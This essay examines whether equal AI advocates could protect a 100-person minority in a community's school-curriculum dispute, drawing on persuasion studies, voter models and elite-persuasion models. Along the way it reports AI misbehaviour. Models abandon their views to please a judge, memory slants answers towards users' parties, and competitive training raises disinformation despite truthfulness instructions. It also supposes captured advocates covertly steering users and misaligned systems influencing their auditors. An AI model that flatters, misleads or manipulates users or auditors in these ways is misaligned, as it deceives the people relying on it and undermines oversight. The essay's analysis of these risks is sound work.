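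Such a gap would be hard to detect by grading the quality of the advocates' arguments. In the study, a separate model compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, and it rated the arguments against its belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. An examiner who graded the community's two advocates this way might therefore pass the dissenters' advocate, or even prefer it, while it kept losing. It would be safer to measure how far each advocate moves people's opinions, then swap their sides and measure again.

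The community could also look for a model that already leans towards separate schools and give that one to the hundred. But that model may be less skilled than its opponent, and an advocate that agrees with the hundred does them little good if it loses most of its debates. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 won 80 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61 percent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

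When the models took turns instead, the second speaker won more than half the debates in every pairing. It could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and the first speaker could not answer its last one. The community can avoid this advantage by having both advocates write at the same time, as in the later debate study with human judges.

### Rented, downloaded and unreleased models

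If each side has to find its own system, the hundred may end up with a weaker one. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the best of these, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on December 1. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Some stronger models are available only inside the companies that built them. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones.

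Coding scores are a rough guide to persuasion, and a smaller model can make up the difference if it is used well. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a small model caught up with a much larger one by choosing among several drafts of each reply. But the majority can use the same method. If the 900 can pay for 12 drafts of every reply and the hundred for only one, their advocates won't argue equally well, even if both are copies of the same model.

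Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, consider the objection that the performance of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf) will depend on how much computing power people can buy. They expect very capable agents to become very cheap, even if richer users can still pay for better ones. They think citizens need tools that are powerful enough, not the best available.

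That is probably right for a parent who needs somebody to check a school budget. But "powerful enough" resembles the courts' standard for a lawyer, whereas Premise 2 requires advocates that argue equally well. The community could meet this higher standard by paying for both advocates and giving them the same model and number of drafts.

### What the suppliers will let a model argue

Suppose the community buys both sides the best model on the market. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study matched AI against champion debaters, argue that the companies that build and control the models could then gain power. Those companies decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could favor one side "even when access among users is perfectly equal".

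For example, a supplier might require its models to stay neutral about religion for everybody in the community. The 900 would lose nothing, because they argue from costs and from the value of mixing children from different families. But the mother who wants religious instruction for her son would have an advocate that would not make her main point.

McKenna has a broader worry, that a few actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments". If most people get their arguments from two or three systems, those systems will influence which reasons people have heard of, even if they never refuse a request. A supplier's rule about religion gives it narrower power, but the rule would affect the hundred more because it removes a particular argument from one side.

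Open-weight models are the natural remedy because no company can change a model that the hundred have already downloaded, though its maker may have censored it or restricted its use by licence. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, point out that Chinese models have to comply with the Chinese Communist Party's rules. When they wrote, users could get around that censorship, and Perplexity had retrained one Chinese model to avoid it, but they warn that this may not always be possible. They also expect Meta and Google to use their licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their own platforms.

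Competition between suppliers also helps, since one company may let its model defend a position that another won't. It helps least with views so unpopular that every large company would be embarrassed to have its model defend them, and some dissenters hold such views.

The community can check for refusals before it signs a contract. The hundred would list the arguments they want to use, and someone would test whether the system makes them properly. The hundred have to write the list themselves, because an official who supports the common curriculum might not think to test arguments about religious instruction.

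### An advocate that answers to its user

Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about shopping, search and social media, but their account of loyalty applies to the school dispute too. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer does, from a go-between such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect most AI agents to be what they call platform agents, go-betweens that large technology companies control and that serve those companies' interests. They would prefer agent advocates, which users control and which act only for their users. To get them, they make three demands:

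1. The public should have broad access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns.
2. Open standards should let different agents work together safely. Credentials would certify what an agent can do and who is accountable for it, and independent clearinghouses would check dealings between agents for fraud and collusion.
3. Market regulation should stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

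The third demand could matter a great deal to the hundred. The majority's assistant is close to a platform agent if they need it for everyday services. If the community is not allowed to block other agents from using the assistant, a mother's own agent could renew her son's bus pass, and she would never have to hear the case for the common curriculum.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that a clearinghouse could let people instruct their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. In persuasion, this rule would keep the majority's AI from addressing a parent whose advocate was much weaker. But someone would still have to grade the agents' capability, and graders can be misled.

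They concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty to its user is "far from solved", because agents may fail to follow instructions or may follow them in ways the user did not want. A company that builds agents for users may also later put its own interests first. Earlier attempts to loosen the platforms' hold on digital technology often failed. They argue that agents have a better chance because an agent can, for instance, run a group chat across several messaging services, so people can leave one service without losing touch with their friends.

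Lazar and Cuéllar explain why a change of loyalty would be dangerous. They argue that one-way messages such as advertisements seldom manipulate anyone, but that relationships can, because we believe people we trust and want their approval. They imagine a user who knowingly befriends an AI companion. Someone else then gains control of it, perhaps by buying the company that provides it, and covertly uses it to steer her. They add that nobody yet knows how well this would work.

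The majority would be especially tempted to tamper with a dissenter's advocate, since parents would consult it about the very question on which the majority wants to change their minds. If it served the majority without their knowledge, the parents would be worse off than with no advocate, because they would have stopped checking what they heard. So the hundred should choose the supplier and be able to dismiss it, even if the community pays, just as a state can pay for a lawyer whom the defendant has picked.

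### Who can read the conversations

A good advocate needs to know its client's worries, including doubts she would never admit to the 900. Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive facing a $300 million securities fraud investigation, confided in an AI this way in late 2025. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, he used Claude to prepare 31 documents, some analysing his legal exposure, without any direction from his lawyers.

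In February 2026, a federal judge ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that prosecutors could see Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Rakoff (2026) held that the exchanges were not protected by attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communication with a lawyer, or by the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. R Street's *Due Processing* explains that Heppner had been talking to software with clear terms of service, not to a lawyer. The law firm Steptoe adds that Rakoff relied on Heppner having no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he shared with Claude.

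Another federal court reached a different conclusion the same month, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that a plaintiff without a lawyer kept work-product protection for material made with a consumer AI tool.

Patti's ruling is more encouraging for people who have only an AI to help them, but it protects only preparation for a lawsuit. A mother who asks her advocate whether her son would be lonely at a small school isn't preparing for one. If the community wants such conversations to stay private, it will have to make its own rule, and the 900 will have a motive to break it, because the majority's AI could use a list of the wavering parents and their reasons.

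A technical barrier would be more reliable than a promise. Kapoor and colleagues want agent advocates to run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. In 2025, however, they thought running open models on personal devices would be infeasible for some time.

The community could publish the advocates' instructions and still protect clients' privacy. A law firm's court filings are usually public, while its meetings with clients are private. Similarly, the community could publish what each advocate tells the people it is trying to persuade, and keep secret what the advocate's own clients tell it.

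### An advocate that copies its user

Another way to make an advocate loyal is to make it resemble the person it serves. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* proposes language models that emulate one user's values and preferences, so that they extend what the user can do without replacing the user. Such a model would keep learning as it was used, and would ask the user questions to find out what they wanted. Gwern's aims are productivity and protection against increasingly powerful AI, not political debate. But the idea should also appeal to dissenters, because a model that shared the mother's values would pursue what she wants.

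Its weakness is that people's values conflict and change. Suppose that after a week of conversations with the majority's AI, the mother begins to doubt that religious instruction matters so much. A model that follows her preferences will adopt her doubt and argue less firmly for separate schools the next evening. The majority's AI would in effect be persuading both the mother and her advocate. A faithful copy would also overlook what she overlooks, so it could help her say what she thinks but would be a poor source of arguments she hadn't thought of.

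An advocate that argued for a side would not have this problem, because it would keep making the case for separate schools as long as anyone wanted to hear it. But it would be loyal to the cause rather than to her, so it would have no reason to tell her if a separate school would be bad for her son.

Good lawyers deal with this by arguing for their clients in public, advising them frankly in private, and letting them decide whether to fight on. The hundred also need both an advocate and a frank adviser. They could use one system with two sets of instructions, or two systems if they doubted that one could keep the roles separate.

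### Whether flattery serves the client

Being frank in private may be the harder of the two jobs, because commercial AI systems already tend slightly to agree with their users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit from the last days before the American midterm elections. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 people asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts, putting each question twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used the memory.

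With the memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Some moved much further. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The answer rated −3 recommended the Democratic candidate, though the judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

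These results are preliminary, the average effect is small, and some of it may be harmless. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has a sick child and says more about health policy, its answer may favour one party only because the answer has become more relevant to her. But nobody had told ChatGPT to take the user's side, whereas an advocate would be told to.

The 2025 debate study found a stronger tendency to please. Before some debates, the researchers gave a model a description of the judge, written so that the judge would seem to disagree with it, and let the model choose which position to defend. The models frequently abandoned their earlier answers for the position the judge seemed likely to favour. Without a description, they rarely switched. Switching is a sensible way to win a debate, but an adviser that abandons its own view to please a client is useless.

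Suppose the 900 offer the 100 a compromise, an hour of religious instruction a day in the common school. An advocate that tries to please its clients tells them that their case for a separate school is overwhelming, so they refuse. They then lose the vote and get nothing. A frank advocate would have warned them they were going to lose, though some of them would have disliked hearing it.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes an AI coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help, which is closer to what dissenters need. But honest advice to compromise may sound just like advice from an advocate the majority has captured. A parent who is unsure could put the same question to a model from another company, as clients sometimes ask a second lawyer. That would be cheap, though it helps less if both models have learned to agree with whoever is asking.

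### What cheap advocacy offers a small group

Even with these faults, AI may leave the hundred much better placed than when only people could argue for them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour. At that rate, an hour with each of the 900 would cost £126,000, or £1,260 for each of the hundred. Few groups of parents could raise that much. The AI in the same study was also more persuasive than the canvassers.

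The researchers suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In one of their experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence. Even a charity that could never hire a fundraising firm might be able to afford the AI.

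Lazar and Cuéllar expect the benefits to be greatest for groups acting together. Civil society organisations could use AI agents to represent a community's interests where they now lack the staff to do so. Something similar has begun in criminal defence, where the Los Angeles County Public Defender's office uses AI to extract relevant information from police reports, saving thousands of staff hours a year, according to R Street.

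Prosecutors use the same kind of tool, and the 900 would have AI as well. Equal access to something cheap can still favour the weaker side, because a first competent adviser helps a group that has had no help more than an extra adviser helps a group with a staff of officials. The warden simulations fit this pattern, since almost all the benefit came from having any warden at all. The evidence from American courts is less encouraging, since people who sue without lawyers still rarely win, even though some now draft their complaints with AI.

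The 900 might also treat the advocate as a replacement for the people it represents. Lazar and Cuéllar think that a society that relies too much on AI systems to speak for otherwise excluded minorities gets only an "ersatz substitute" for including them, because part of the value of inclusion comes from people taking part in person. The 900 might spend an hour with the dissenters' advocate, find it reasonable, and decide that they don't need to meet the mother.

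The advocate would serve a dissenter better by helping her speak for herself, as Mill's standard requires. A model several months behind the best could probably do that.

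## Whether equal advocacy would last

Suppose the community has met the first part of Premise 4 by giving both sides equally good, loyal advocates. The arrangement must then last through years of conversations, upgrades and budget votes.

### Who listens, round after round

This model is only an illustration. A community of 1,000 residents starts with 100 dissenters. Conversations take place in rounds, and anyone who hears the other side's advocate in a round has a 5 percent chance of switching sides.

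If only the dissenters listen, 95 percent of them remain after each round, so after t rounds their share of the community is 0.10 × 0.95^t. It halves in about 14 rounds. An advocate of their own might help them answer the majority's AI and cut their chance of switching to 2 percent per round. Their share would then halve in about 34 rounds. Defence alone slows the decline but can't stop it, because nobody joins the dissenters.

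If everyone hears the other side's advocate, five of the 100 dissenters join the majority in the first round, and 45 of the 900 people in the majority become dissenters. Dissent rises to 14 percent and keeps moving towards 50 percent.

Exposure could also be proportional to each side's numbers, as it might be under per-head allocation. In each round, a dissenter has a 90 percent chance of hearing the majority's advocate, while a member of the majority has a 10 percent chance of hearing the dissenters' advocate. On average, 4.5 people switch in each direction, so the dissenters' expected share stays at 10 percent.

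| Who hears the other side's advocate | Dissent after 1 round | After 14 rounds | After 34 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dissenters, with no advocate of their own | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Only dissenters, with an advocate of their own | 9.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Everyone | 14% | 41% | 49% |
| People in proportion to the other side's numbers | 10% on average | 10% on average | 10% on average |

The drift towards one half doesn't show that equal exposure is fair. The model assumes that both sides persuade equally well whatever the merits of their case, so a single resident who wanted to abolish schooling would also eventually have about half the community on their side. If dissenters instead switch at 5 percent per round and majority members at 1 percent, dissent settles at about 17 percent.

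Dissent stays at 10 percent if the dissenters' advocate wins over just five of the 900 people in the majority each round, replacing the five dissenters who leave. Because it has nine times as many people to persuade, it can be nine times less effective per listener than the majority's advocate. If only the dissenters listen, dissent eventually dies out unless their advocate reduces the chance of switching to zero. Over a long period, having both sides listen to each other's advocates may therefore protect dissent better than matching the advocates' skill exactly.

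The fixed chance of switching is the model's least realistic assumption. Suppose 50 of the hundred switch at 10 percent per round and the other 50 never switch. The average chance of switching still starts at 5 percent, but the number of dissenters never falls below 50. Some converts would also return to their old view, since much of the effect of a single conversation fades within a month. With these corrections, one-way persuasion reduces dissent less than the table suggests, though a system that repeats the conversations would also have time to try to persuade the 50 who hadn't switched.

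### How chance can end dissent

Dissent can drift away from 10 percent even if its expected share is 10 percent. When each view gets exposure in proportion to how many people hold it, chance will usually change the number of dissenters by a few per round, and nothing pushes it back toward 10 percent.

Researchers study this process with the voter model, in which a randomly chosen person adopts the view of another randomly chosen person at each step. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, explains why a finite group always ends up agreeing. Chance eventually brings everyone to the same view, and the process then stops because nobody is left with a different view to copy.

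Because each view's expected share never changes, its chance of winning equals its starting share. If dissent starts at 10 percent, its expected final share is also 10 percent. The only possible final shares are zero and 100 percent, so dissent has a 10 percent chance of taking over the whole community and a 90 percent chance of disappearing.

This can take a very long time. Redner gives the average time to unanimity as −N[(1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + ρ ln ρ], where N is the size of the group, ρ is the starting share of one view, and each person copies someone once per unit of time on average. For 1,000 people and a starting share of 10 percent, that is about 325 units. In the school model only one hearing in 20 changes a mind, so unanimity would take about 6,500 rounds, or 125 years of weekly conversations. A village of 100 with ten dissenters would reach unanimity in about 12 years. In a sizable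 community, one-way persuasion is therefore a much more urgent threat than chance.

Stubbornness also improves the dissenters' odds. Redner describes a version in which people differ in how readily they change their minds, and a view's chance of taking over depends on how stubborn its supporters are as well as how many there are. If each of the hundred dissenters is nine times as hard to move as each of the 900, the dissenting view has an even chance of taking over. Parents who care deeply about religious instruction might be that stubborn, while many of the 900 hardly care about the curriculum.

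*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of such models, also discusses "zealots", people who never change their view. Even a few zealots on each side make consensus impossible. An AI advocate that always argues for its assigned side has a similar effect, as long as the community keeps it running and people keep hearing it. It could also revive a view that no resident holds any more.

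### New dissenters

Real communities also get new dissenters whom no advocate has persuaded. Families move in, children grow up and become parents, and some people change their minds on their own. The noisy voter model represents this by letting people occasionally choose a view at random instead of copying someone, so unanimity is never permanent.

The outcome depends heavily on how often people choose at random. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices*, a 2018 study of the model, finds that a group of N people spends most of its time near unanimity if the share of random choices is below 2/(N + 2), though the view it agrees on can change. Above that threshold, which is about 0.2 percent for 1,000 people, both views usually have substantial support. The threshold also depends on who talks to whom, according to *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016).

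Random choices are a crude stand-in for new parents, because they favour neither side and so push opinion towards an even split. A small supply of new dissenters would change the result even if only dissenters had to listen. Suppose one new dissenter appears each round. If dissenters without an advocate lose 5 percent of their number each round, they level off at 20 people, where the loss equals one person. An advocate that cuts the loss to 2 percent raises that level to 50, so it permanently increases the number of dissenters rather than only delaying their disappearance.

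However, the majority can influence that supply. Once the community adopts the common curriculum, every child learns under it, and fewer may grow up wanting anything else.

Redner warns that nobody has calibrated the more elaborate voter models with real social data, and suggests they might be viewed as instructive theoretical games. Starnini and colleagues note that a version with random choices reproduced some statistical features of American presidential elections. But none of these models can predict how many dissenters a particular community will have in ten years. They are more useful for comparing arrangements, where the most important factor is whether anyone can join the dissenters.

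### Leaders who choose how divided people are

The advocates described so far follow fixed rules, but in practice the people who control them will decide when to use them and on whom. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that governs but needs majority support for each policy, and asks what distribution of opinion it would create if it could.

In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers. The elite knows its current preference but not its future ones. It gains a fixed benefit if its preferred policy passes, and it can pay to shift public support before the decision. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, and public support stays at its new level until someone shifts it again.

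Suppose, for illustration, that a win is worth 100 to the elite who run a community, and that shifting support by d percentage points costs them d²/4. They would then pay for a shift of up to 20 points. If 90 percent of residents favour the common curriculum and the elite decide they now want separate schools, they need a 40-point shift to bring that down to 50 percent. It would cost 400, so they give up. If support had been 55 percent, the same change of policy would have cost about 6.

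A single elite therefore benefits from an evenly divided public, because it can cheaply reverse a small majority when its own preference changes. Kunievsky proves that such an elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. Cheaper persuasion makes those shifts larger. If AI cut costs to a tenth in the example, the 40-point shift would cost 40 and the officials would make it.

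This seems to contradict the story of the 1,000 to none vote, but Kunievsky's elite gains nothing from unanimity itself, so it has no reason to convert the last hundred people when 900 votes are enough. A majority that wants everyone's agreement, perhaps because it looks more legitimate, has a motive that the model leaves out. Officials who wanted to keep their options open might protect dissent instead, but they would be keeping the dissenters as a reserve of votes that they could later use against the dissenters' own cause.

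Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which has the same persuasion technology, takes turns in power with the first, and always wants the opposite policy. An even split is now risky, because the rival can tip it as cheaply as the first elite can. The elite in power may prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than a win is worth. With the first set of numbers, that majority is 70 percent. If the cost of persuasion halves, the safe majority rises to 78 percent. If the cost falls below about a sixth of its original level, even unanimity isn't safe.

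Competition can produce either more agreement or more division. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, the two elites can end up preserving large majorities when persuasion is expensive. When it is cheap, they move opinion towards an even split because neither can secure a majority that the other can't overturn.

The hundred dissenters differ from the second elite because they never take a turn in power. Two sides with identical technology can still have very different influence if only one of them governs. Kunievsky also assumes that an elite can shift opinion at a cost that doesn't depend on how good its reasons are. If it costs more to persuade people of a bad policy than a good one, as one would hope, the elites would have less freedom than they do in the model.

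### Pressure from the majority and from rivals

Equal advocacy has a political weakness, because the people who pay for the dissenters' advocate are the ones it argues against. The 900 can weaken it without abolishing it. They can postpone an upgrade, or appoint an overseer who checks one side more strictly than the other, as critics accuse the American broadcasting regulator of doing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent improvements in models' general abilities have substantially increased their political persuasiveness. Two advocates that were equal in January may therefore be unequal in June if one side gets a new model and the other side's upgrade is postponed, even if nobody trained the new model to persuade.

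Both sides also have a reason to seek an advantage, since a small one can decide a close vote and each side may suspect the other of looking for one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, show how such competition can affect the arguments. They had two small open models write campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates. Another model played 20 voters, who chose between competing statements. The researchers then trained the models on the winning statements. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the voters had thought of each statement.

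After training, each model won between 52 and 55 percent of the vote against its untrained version. But the share of statements containing disinformation also rose, from 5.7 to about 7 percent for one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for the other, even though the models were told to remain truthful. Populist rhetoric also became more common.

The voters were simulated, and disinformation rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points. When the same researchers trained the models to write popular social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for one model under the second method but fell for the other. But in the election task, it rose for both models under both training methods.

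If the 900 and the 100 both trained their advocates this way, their gains in votes would probably cancel out, but the debate would contain more falsehoods. An examiner would still find the advocates equally persuasive. A community could therefore keep the advocates equally capable for years while the debate got steadily worse, and neither side could safely stop training first.

The dissenters also lose political protection as their number falls. If their advocate costs $20,000 a year, that is $200 per person for 100 dissenters but $1,000 per person for 20, and somebody will call it a waste. A rule that gives an advocate to any view with at least 20 supporters would make this worse, because the dissenters would lose their advocate when they needed it most. If the dissenters were the only ones who listened and 5 percent of those remaining switched in each round, a group of 100 would fall below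 20 after 32 rounds.

One answer is to count supporters only when deciding whether to create an advocate, and never as a reason to withdraw it. The argument that listeners need to hear a good case for each option supports this, because the other 980 residents need that case as much as they did before. But that argument can't support keeping every advocate forever. The community might close one that nobody has asked to hear in ten years.

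### Entrenchment, independent money and outside audit

The community could entrench equal advocacy by making it harder to change than an ordinary rule. Many constitutions require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for amendments, but neither threshold would protect the hundred dissenters from 900 opponents. A 95 percent threshold would protect them at first. But if the dissenters were the only ones who listened, persuasion could bring the majority to 95 percent in about 14 rounds, and the majority could then repeal the safeguard.

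It would be safer to require the consent of a council that the dissenters elect, or two votes held several years apart. The council could refuse reasonable changes, so a delay may be the better choice. Delay protects best against a majority quickly won by persuasion, because many converts may have changed their minds again by the second vote.

An entrenched rule that names a model would also be out of date within months. The rule should instead set the largest permitted gap between the advocates and require that everybody can hear both, while leaving the choice of equipment open. Today's residents would still be binding future ones, but this is easier to defend for a rule that keeps debate open than for one that settles the curriculum.

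Independent funding would mean the dissenters' advocate no longer depended on the annual budget vote. The community could set aside $500,000 at the start and pay for the advocate from the income, which would be $20,000 a year at a 4 percent return. A fixed fund would not keep the two sides equal if the majority started spending much more, so a matching rule might work better. Each dollar spent on the majority's advocate would add a dollar to the dissenters' account, so the 900 could not gain an advantage simply by spending more.

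Matching works only for spending that somebody can see. The 900 include the officials who write the school newsletter and design the enrolment form, and their volunteers could run a second AI from home. The dissenters could also run a second AI, but they have fewer volunteers.

An outside auditor could test the advocates whenever either side changed its model, and suspend the majority's system if the gap between them was too large. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,400 people across two groups, which is more than the community has. Many communities could share the cost of one test if they used the same models, but results from a general audience might not apply to a local dispute about schools.

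Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives could influence the people who audit them. An auditor who spends a week questioning the majority's advocate and concludes that it is fair may have been misled by the advocate. Auditors should therefore rely on measured changes of opinion among people who don't know which side is under investigation, and on logs that the dissenters can also inspect.

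Each of these remedies needs somebody willing to enforce it against the 900. If the council, the fund's trustees and the auditor all depend on the same officials for their jobs, all three safeguards may fail. A regional court or government could appoint them instead, but the problem would remain if the same majority controlled the region.

### When people stop trusting arguments

Listeners may also change in ways that no institution controls. A parent who has spent enough evenings with two advocates, each able to argue just as well for the opposite conclusion, may stop listening to reasons and ask only whether a speaker is on her side.

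That may be a sensible defence for someone who can't check the arguments herself. It would also protect the dissenters from one-way persuasion, because if nobody ever switches, there will still be a hundred dissenters however long the majority's AI argues with them.

But the same distrust would keep the 900 from hearing anything that might change their minds. The dissenters would have an advocate and a fair share of time, but they would never get more than 10 percent of the vote. General distrust favours whichever side is already ahead, and it helps groups that keep members loyal by telling them never to listen to outsiders. Families might let in only messages that their own AI had approved.

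Equal advocacy could make this better or worse. A second advocate can show a parent which claims fail when checked, and so teach her to be selective. It can also leave her with two polished cases and no idea how to choose between them. The experiments in which people were told about a chatbot's bias or instructions don't settle which is more likely, because they covered single conversations.

People also adapted to earlier changes in how arguments spread, such as printing and radio, without giving up on arguments. They learned, unevenly and sometimes after a lot of harm, which sources to trust. Parents could do the same with AI advocates if the claims were easy to check and the advocates had public records of their past errors. An advocate caught inventing a budget figure should then find it harder to convince anyone. This would give both sides a reason to be accurate even without an auditor,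 but only if they expect to face the same listeners again and can't replace a discredited advocate with a new one under another name.
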